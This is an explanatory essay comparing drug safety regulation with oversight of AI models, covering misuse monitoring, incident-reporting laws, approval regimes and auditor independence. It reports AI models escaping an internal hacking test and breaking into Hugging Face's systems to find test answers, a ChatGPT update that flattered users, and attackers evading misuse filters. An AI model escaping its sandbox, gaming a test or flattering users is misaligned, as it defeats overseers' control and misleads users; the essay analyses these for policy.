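Suppose a regulator's database holds 200 reports about one drug, 20 of which describe liver failure, and 10,000 reports about all other drugs, 100 of which describe liver failure. Liver failure makes up 10 percent of the reports for this drug and 1 percent for the others, so the reporting ratio is 10. This drug easily meets a common rule of thumb for investigating, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a result unlikely to be due to chance.

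The calculation uses only reports and leaves out how many people took the drug without trouble, so the ratio doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. If a million people took it and the 20 cases are the only ones, the risk is 1 in 50,000. If doctors reported only 6 percent of cases, there were about 330 and the risk is about 1 in 3,000, but the ratio is still 10.

The ratio can also change when the drug's danger doesn't. If a news story prompts 800 more people to report that the drug gave them nausea, the 20 liver cases become 2 percent of 1,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 2. A drug for people who already have liver disease will attract reports of liver failure even if it is harmless. The ratio is therefore only a lead, and the regulator can't follow it up without data on everyone who took the drug.

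### Searching health records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm in health records instead of waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, has been fully operational since 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records but convert them to a common format. Researchers working for the FDA send each organisation the same program, which might count how many people started a drug and how many later went to hospital with bleeding. The organisations run the program on their own computers and send back totals.

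The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this helps. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Its researchers used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found that the warfarin users bled about twice as often. Doctors had probably reported a larger share of the bleeding on dabigatran because the drug was new. The comparison didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, so it wasn't conclusive, but it gave the FDA good reason to distrust the raw reports.

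If a question remains, the FDA can require the company to run another study. It can also restrict distribution. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. When it came onto the American market in 1998, only registered doctors could prescribe it, only registered pharmacies could dispense it, and women who might conceive had to take pregnancy tests.

The last resort is to withdraw the drug, which can take years if the company resists. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. The FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2020 and did so in April 2023.

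### What drug monitoring misses

Most harm from drugs is never reported to regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found by searching intensively with those in official reporting systems. In the median study, 94 percent were unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was still 85 percent.

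*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, another review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin peel away and many patients die. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, but only 4 percent reached the national monitoring programme. Doctors could hardly have overlooked such a severe reaction, so a small number of reports can't show that a drug is safe.

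Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, and about 20 million Americans took it. In a trial published in 2000, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 in a similar-sized group on naproxen, an older painkiller. The published article included only 17 of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA added a warning in 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug after patients on rofecoxib in a second trial had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo.

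Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) pooled the trials and concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Voluntary reports had been little help in detecting the harm, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who treats one has no particular reason to blame a painkiller.

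Voluntary reports of harm from AI would also miss increases in common kinds of harm. An unfamiliar kind of attack might attract attention, but if M doubled the number of successful phishing emails, no victim would notice anything unusual about their own case.

Studies after approval can settle such questions, but companies don't always finish them. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments and submitted results on another 8, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell quote. The FDA had only recently gained the power to require such studies and fine companies that neglect them, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*.

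More recent figures are better. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes an analysis of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, in which companies had completed 76 of 88 trials. The analysis covered only trials of safety or efficacy, so it isn't strictly comparable with the older one. Companies published results for 94 percent of the completed efficacy trials but only 75 percent of the safety trials.

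### A patient seeks help and a misuser hides

In misuse monitoring, a developer tracks how people use its released models to find and stop harmful use. Automated filters usually scan requests and answers first. They block some and flag others for investigators, who review the rest of the account's activity and search for linked accounts. The developer may then ban the user and warn the victims, the police or other developers.

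A patient with liver failure goes to hospital and wants the doctor to find the cause, but someone using M to attack a hospital tries to hide what they are doing. They may say they are testing the hospital's security, divide the attack into harmless-looking requests and spread those over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. The companies wanted to train their own models, but a criminal group could hide in the same way.

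The victims of an attack may not know that AI was involved. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers are a second line of defence when drug regulation fails, and that few people play a comparable role for AI.

The developer of a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers) can see in its logs what each user asked, what the model answered and which commands it ran, whereas a drug company doesn't know who took its tablets. The developer can also see failed attempts, which seldom leave a trace in drug monitoring. But it usually can't see whether a plan worked after the user left the conversation, and under some business customers' contracts it keeps no logs.

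Even complete logs are hard to search for something rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with M each day, and 100 of those conversations are serious attempts at a cyberattack. A filter that catches 95 percent of attempts and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 will flag 95 attempts and about 100,000 innocent conversations. Investigators would have to check roughly 1,000 flags to find each attempt. A second filter would reduce the work, but it would miss some of the attempts the first one caught.

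### What companies' threat reports disclose

The main public evidence from misuse monitoring is the threat reports that developers publish a few times a year. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude, Anthropic's model, they worked for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

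OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that the networks mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods and did not gain new abilities. That finding is directly relevant to whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it is based on logs that only OpenAI can read.

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how little one company's logs may reveal. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had not come back, OpenAI would probably have recorded only a successful refusal.

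Threat reports help people who defend networks, but as evidence about a model they resemble case reports in a medical journal, because the company chooses which cases to publish. They seldom give the total number of serious cases, how long each one went on before anyone noticed, or an estimate of how many the filters missed. Without those figures, a rise from five published cases to ten could mean more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report left out technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could have searched for.

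Someone checking M's capability report would benefit most from knowing whether any real misuse contradicts it. If an attacker gets M to break into a network on its own, the developer should publish which version the attacker used, which of the 30 test tasks the attack resembled, and why the testers had not gotten M to do the same.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

Reporting laws are meant to make disclosure depend less on the developer's goodwill. In July 2026 an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, showed how much California's law leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how an intruder carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in the company's systems within hours. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models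 were responsible. They had escaped from an internal hacking test and were looking for the answers to it.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state decided that the intrusion didn't meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law also covers catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers some deception by models, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it.

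Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Outsiders don't know whether other developers have had such incidents without disclosing them.

The EU's Code of Practice has a wider trigger and shorter deadlines.

| | US drug law | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
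|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious event that the label doesn't list, whatever the cause | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | Serious harm, including cyberattacks, if the model's involvement is known or reasonably likely |
| First deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
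| Follow-up | Within 15 days of new information | Optional | At least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| What the public sees | A database of reports without patients' names | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of approval | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
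| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report is binding |

SB 53 sets the same 15-day reporting deadline as drug law but covers a far narrower range of incidents. A drug company has to report a single unexpected hospital stay, while an AI developer in California doesn't have to report breaking into another company if nobody gets hurt. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Unlike the drug form, it doesn't ask for anything like a lot number, so the state might not learn which version of a model was responsible.

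Developers report much more under the Code. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they name the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. They also report patterns in near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The Commission published a standard template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

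The intrusion at Hugging Face appears to fall under the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But the Code's deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report. The Code partly makes up for this by calling for developers to search police reports, news and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report harm.

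Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese news report (Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, 2026). The Commission couldn't yet have fined anyone, because its powers to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines didn't take effect until August 2 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

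American reporting duties are likely to grow, but not quickly. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law requires reports within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked California for a tougher law.

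On November 18, California published recommendations, which are not law, that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The federal Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws.

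### Recalling a model

A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model much faster than a company can recall a drug. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version within four days. Merck could stop selling rofecoxib in a day, but it couldn't remove the tablets people already had at home. A developer can also withdraw one ability and leave the rest, for instance by cutting off M's access to network tools.

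Withdrawing M doesn't take back what it has already produced. If M has written working attack software for someone, that person still has the software.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It can remove the files from its own site and ask others to do the same, but people who have copies can keep using them. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and their requests never pass through the developer's servers. An open-weight model therefore needs stronger evidence before release than a hosted model with the same test results.

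A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for six months before publishing its weights, and use the logs to look for dangers that the tests missed. This would probably reveal careless misuse and unexpected abilities. But someone planning a serious attack could wait for the weights, so six months without signs of danger would be weak evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

### Letting outsiders query the logs

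A system modeled on Sentinel could let outsiders learn from developers' logs without reading anyone's conversations. Developers would convert their logs to a common format. An outside body would then write a query, which might ask for the number of accounts that used M to scan networks they didn't own, how many of those accounts the developer had flagged, and the average delay before flagging. Each developer would run the query on its own servers and return only totals and averages.

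The technical part looks feasible. In 2024, Anthropic published Clio, a system that sorts conversations into topics and shows analysts summaries of large groups instead of individual chats. But Sentinel depends on several conditions that AI lacks.

Sentinel's data come from insurers and health systems, which usually have no stake in whether a particular drug looks safe. An AI developer would be answering questions about its own product, and could interpret a query narrowly or run it on logs from which it had deleted unfavorable cases. The outside body would need staff on site to watch the query run and to compare a sample of the flagged conversations with the totals.

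Medical records also contain standard codes for both the treatment and the outcome, so a researcher can count people who took dabigatran and were later diagnosed with bleeding. Conversation logs have no code for a successful attack, and the harm appears in someone else's records, if anywhere. Outsiders would have to use a filter to decide which conversations were dangerous, and the filter's mistakes would affect every total.

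Privacy rules are a bigger obstacle to monitoring AI misuse than to monitoring drugs. Medicare, for example, bars researchers from publishing counts of between 1 and 10 patients, because small counts can identify people. This rarely matters when a drug has harmed thousands, but even three cases of catastrophic AI misuse would be a major finding. The outside body would therefore need permission to see small counts in confidence and then to read the conversations behind them.

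A system like this would be poor at measuring how much harm M causes but much better at measuring how well the developer detects attackers. Suppose the outside body opens 60 accounts to imitate attackers, without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 45 of them, its detection rate is about 75 percent. If it also found 30 real attackers in the same period, there were probably at least 40 real attackers in total, and more if they hide better than the imitators. Drug regulators get a similar estimate of underreporting from studies like those that Hazell and Shakir reviewed.

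The other good use is tracing attack software to the model that wrote it. When investigators recover such software from a victim's computers, they could ask every large developer whether its model had written the code. An attacker who divides the work between several models might look harmless in each company's logs, and only a query across all of them would reveal the whole attack. This needs a legal route for the request and common rules on how long developers keep logs, but no new science.

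### When the first case is too late

Drug monitoring works by counting people whom a drug has already harmed. It succeeds if 20 cases of liver failure lead to a warning that prevents 2,000 more. That reasoning fails for a harm that could kill many people the first time it happens. Carpenter and Ezell mention what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices.

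A period without harm after release is also very weak evidence about rare events. If a model has been public for a year without causing a catastrophe, the statistical "rule of three" lets one say with 95 percent confidence only that such catastrophes happen less than about three times a year. Ruling out a rate of one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the model and the people misusing it would have to stay the same throughout.

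Misuse monitoring does have one advantage over drug monitoring, because it can record failed attempts. If the best attackers got M through a third of an attack in March and two-thirds in June, the developer would have some warning before anyone succeeded. A filter can also block even the first attempt, if it recognises the attempt as misuse. To show that the filter would do so, the developer has to test it on realistic attempts before release, and the quality of that test matters as much as the quality of the tests on M.

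How far a developer can rely on monitoring depends on the harm. For fraud or phishing, a developer could reasonably release M on moderate evidence, watch the logs closely and withdraw a feature if losses rise. It couldn't reasonably do the same if M might help someone make a pandemic weapon, because by the time the harm showed up in the data, it would be too late to prevent it by withdrawing M.

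## The power to refuse, on which the other safeguards rest

A harm like that can be prevented only if someone can stop M before its release. Today that is usually M's own developer, whereas for a drug it is the FDA. The FDA seldom issues a final refusal, but sponsors pay for large trials, keep records for years and let inspectors read patients' charts because the agency could refuse approval.

### Why a veto produces evidence

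Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take some further step. Many rules include only the required testing or only the power to refuse. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made some developers report test results to the government, but gave it no power to block a model that did badly. A city that caps the number of taxis can refuse a licence, but the cap doesn't require drivers to be tested.

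A regulator that needs test results to make its decision can set conditions on how the firm produces them. If a sponsor loses patients' charts, or a clinic turns an inspector away, the FDA can disregard the data, and the sponsor may have to repeat a trial that took three years. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

A reputation for hiding results could also slow all of a drug company's future applications. Even rich companies depend on these, since they earn most from their newest drugs, partly because of patents. An AI developer would have even more reason to keep a regulator's trust, because it would submit a new model within months.

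These incentives depend on firms believing that the agency might refuse. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, which its advisers had opposed. Within weeks, Eli Lilly announced that it would seek accelerated approval for donanemab, a similar antibody, using plaque data from a trial with fewer than 300 patients.

### Steps short of refusal

The FDA declined to approve Lilly's Alzheimer's drug donanemab in January 2023. It sent a complete response letter, which lists what an application lacks, and asked for data on at least 100 patients who had been on the drug for a year. Lilly then submitted a trial of about 1,700 patients in which donanemab modestly slowed their decline, and the agency approved the drug in July 2024.

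The FDA can also step in much earlier. It can place a clinical hold on a trial before the first dose or at any time afterwards, for instance when a patient dies unexpectedly. A partial hold might let patients continue on a low dose but stop anyone from moving to a higher one. If the 60-day check shows that an application is incomplete, the agency can refuse to file it, and the review doesn't begin.

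The FDA's most famous refusal was a series of requests for more data. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the evidence of safety weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking in late 1961 when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects, and the company then withdrew its application.

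In 1962 Congress changed the default, so a sponsor now has to wait for explicit approval. The default matters as much as the length of the review. If a government had 30 days to examine M and the developer could release it on day 31 regardless, a slow or understaffed reviewer would have the same effect as a satisfied one.

An AI regulator could use similar intermediate steps. It could decline to start the review period until M's developer supplied the transcripts, ask for another month of testing with a positive control, or allow a release without network tools. Because the developer could fix each of these problems, the regulator could take these steps on moderate evidence, whereas a permanent ban would need much more.

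### How far AI meets the conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs, including an identifiable product, identifiable firms, measurable risks, visible testing and enforceable rules. In 2024 they doubted that AI met these conditions, but warned against concluding that it never could. As of late 2026, AI meets some of them much better than others.

AI only partly meets the product condition. A hash identifies which weights the developer tested, but customers can still fine-tune the model or build software around it.

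The firms are easier to identify, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may even need an industry with few firms. But cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller developers. Companies that deploy a model also often know much less about it than the company that trained it.

Measuring risk is perhaps the biggest obstacle. A regulator can estimate the probability that a drug will damage the liver, but not the probability that someone will attack a hospital with M's help. Testers can only measure whether a model can do particular tasks. They do this best for cyberattack, where a model either gets through a simulated network or doesn't. The evidence on biological weapons is much vaguer, and verdicts on automated AI research depend heavily on judgement. A regulator could therefore most easily defend a refusal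 based on cyberattack capabilities.

Testing an AI model is also harder for outsiders to detect than a drug trial, because a developer can do it on its own servers. Few people are looking, either. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six members, while American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

To enforce a ban on unapproved models, a regulator has to know that they exist. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so companies that rent out computing power could report unusually big jobs. This reporting wouldn't cover developers in countries that refuse to take part, and a dangerous model released in one country can do harm in every other. Drug regulation gives some reason to hope that countries with weaker rules would tighten them. European regulators long asked for less evidence than the FDA, but over time they moved towards its standards, rather than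 the FDA lowering its standards to match theirs.

### The drug comparison in Washington

Trump administration officials took up the comparison with drugs in the spring of 2026 and had mostly dropped it by the summer. In April Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release such models only once they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then promised that the president would empower innovators and not bureaucracy. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing drug-style approval for AI,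 treats her statement as a partial retreat.

A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report. The White House called off the signing because Trump worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed on June 2, so the shorter review period may have been the main change.

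The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", who get a model early to strengthen their defences. NPR wrongly reported that the 30 days were counted back from public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyberattack abilities. A model whose only dangerous ability was designing pathogens would therefore fall outside the scheme.

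The order also bars agencies from using its framework as authority to require licensing or clearance before release. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Developers have some reasons to volunteer for review. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions influence over the choice of trusted partners and credibility with security agencies. These rewards are weakest where a review would be most useful, because a developer that fears a bad result expects to gain less credibility by taking part and can stay away.

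The framework was also confidential. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what the government asked for or what it would do about a worrying result.

Later that month the companies made a broader promise, the White House Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page agreement on "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only a start.

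The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release M on January 2 without breaking any pledge then due.

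Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block certain models, subject to challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. Nobody had published the text by mid-September.

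The Ban Superintelligence Act would go much further than drug law. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would need a permit from a new federal department even to work on advanced AI, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The department could change its definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. The bill's supporters include Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but it's unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it, and Trump could veto it.

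### What the EU can stop

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than any American agency has under the order or the Accord, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

| | FDA | EU AI Office | US government under the June order and the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The sponsor needs approval | The developer assesses the risk and needs no approval | Access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
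| Records | Can demand them | Can demand them | Depends on the developer |
| Testing and inspection | Inspects trial sites and reanalyses data | Can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Can test models that developers offer |
| After release | Can withdraw approval | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power to withdraw one |
| Penalties | Loss of approval, seizure, prosecution | Fines | None |

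The FDA and the AI Office differ mainly in who has to act when the evidence is poor. A drug stays off the market if its sponsor's trial is inconclusive, but M can go on sale in Europe after inconclusive tests unless the Commission builds a case for restricting it. In this respect the AI Act resembles America's drug law of 1906, which let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market but not block their sale beforehand.

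### The case for approval

The US government gained the power to block most new drugs only after a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, begins with a company that in 1937 dissolved a popular antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It shipped 633 crates, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

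Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a 2024 Nobel prize for work on neural networks, argues that the profit motive won't make large companies develop AI safely and that only government regulation can force them to do more safety research. In 2024 he backed a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill, which would not have been approval regulation because developers would have assessed the risk themselves.

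*Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator decide whether a developer can train and release a model. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need permission to train. It would submit the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and a description of the developer's security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. Once the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out the terms of deployment and what the developer had to keep monitoring.

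The scheme borrows mainly from aircraft certification, and *Certified Safe* cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, and leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft that American regulators had certified. Aviation's record is still very good, but the regulator had decades to work out what a safe aircraft has to do. *Certified Safe* counts listing what a safe AI system has to do, and finding reliable experiments to test those requirements, among the scheme's main difficulties.

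AI Now values the FDA's ability to make companies produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have, and it wants governments to act before release as well as after. But it doesn't recommend copying the whole agency.

### What delay costs

Opponents of approval argue first that people suffer while a regulator deliberates. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses beta blockers as its main example. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took several more years to approve it for angina and high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. Officials get the blame when a drug kills people, but seldom when patients die waiting for a good one, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

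Research on drugs partly supports this. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The number had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the law can't account for the whole decline.

Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and the agency used the money to hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, which suggests that much of the old delay had come from a shortage of staff. Shortening the delay did more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000.

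The fees also came with deadlines. Carpenter and two other colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis.

A standard FDA review takes about ten months, about 7 percent as long as the 12 or more years a drug typically has on the market before cheap copies arrive. The essay says an AI model stays current for 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent of its useful life and a 90-day review 20 to 30 percent. On this measure, a 30-day review is comparable to a drug review, and a 90-day review is much more of a burden. The essay instead compares the model's 10 to 15 months with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but most of those years go into discovery and trials.

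A regulator could also reduce the harm from waiting by reviewing M while the developer was still testing it, letting hospitals use M first to find flaws in their own networks, or approving everything except the disputed tools. Still, delaying a general-purpose model holds up all its uses at once, including medical research, whereas delaying a drug affects only the patients who need it.

### Big companies and unknown harms

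Approval could also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a late release better than a start-up or a university. A regulator can reduce this advantage. *Certified Safe* would exempt models below its computing threshold, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. But if approval works best in an industry with few firms, as Carpenter and Ezell suspect, a regulator may find it convenient to keep the number small.

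A harder problem is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of the worst harms, so an AI regulator couldn't weigh them against a model's benefits the way the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. Carpenter and Ezell warn that an imagined catastrophe shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive response. Supporters of approval can reply that an unknown probability isn't necessarily a low one. Legislators could also decide once that any model able to carry out certain attacks must have certain safeguards before its developer may release it. The regulator would then only have to judge whether M was such a model.

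Carpenter and Ezell would prefer that governments learn from lighter rules first, as the United States did with drugs between 1906 and 1938. They concede that the most severe harms from AI might leave no good chance to correct the rules afterwards.

In the United States, approval also faces a constitutional objection. The essay argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring permission to release one could be an unlawful restraint on speech before anyone has heard it. No American court has ruled on such a scheme for AI models, since none exists. The essay instead proposes voluntary testing, with early access for people who defend networks, which is close to what the June order set up.

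### When reviewers depend on the companies they review

A veto is of little use if the people advising on it would suffer for recommending a refusal. The user fees that sped up drug reviews now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs. The fee for a new application is usually more than $4 million. The sponsor owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the law sets the terms, so no company can punish the agency by withholding its fee. But every five years the agency negotiates with the industry over the targets attached to the fees, which are mostly about speed.

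AI evaluators are more exposed because their access depends on the goodwill of a single developer. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Goldman, but it also depends on companies' cooperation, and Congress had approved only up to $10 million to expand it.

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. This gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal qualifications for auditors.

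An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there had to get pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned by lottery, paid from a central fund, and subjected to spot checks on their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

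A false "below the limit" is also the error to worry about in M's report. The companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. This wouldn't require a new law, and it would also help under a full approval regime. The American aviation regulator could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

### Models at work before release

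The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, but while Kelsey was asking for more data, the company gave sample tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, which the law then allowed without the agency's permission. *Certified Safe* cites an FDA count of 17 affected births in the United States. Since the 1962 law, a sponsor has had to file with the FDA before the first person takes the drug.

A gate at M's public release would leave the same gap, because the developer might already have used M for months to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so a review before public release would not have stopped them. Someone could also steal an unreleased model and start using it the same day, whereas a failed drug, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, sits on a shelf and interests almost nobody.

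Strict approval rules for release could even widen the gap. If releasing a model takes months of review and using it internally takes none, a developer has a reason to keep its strongest model inside the company, where it can speed up research without any outsider testing it.

The equivalent of the 1962 reform would be to require the regulator's approval before wide internal use. The developer would test M in isolation and show the results to the regulator before giving M access to the company's code and computers. If M tried to escape, the regulator could suspend that access, as with a clinical hold. *Certified Safe* also recommends requiring permission to train, but that decision would have to rest on a forecast because the model can't be tested before it exists.

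Both gates would be hard to enforce because a company can secretly run a model on its own servers, whereas it can't secretly sell a drug to millions of people. *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned internal use as a chief problem. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators would be the most likely to notice it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state can't stop that use based on a summary.

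### Which checks work without a veto

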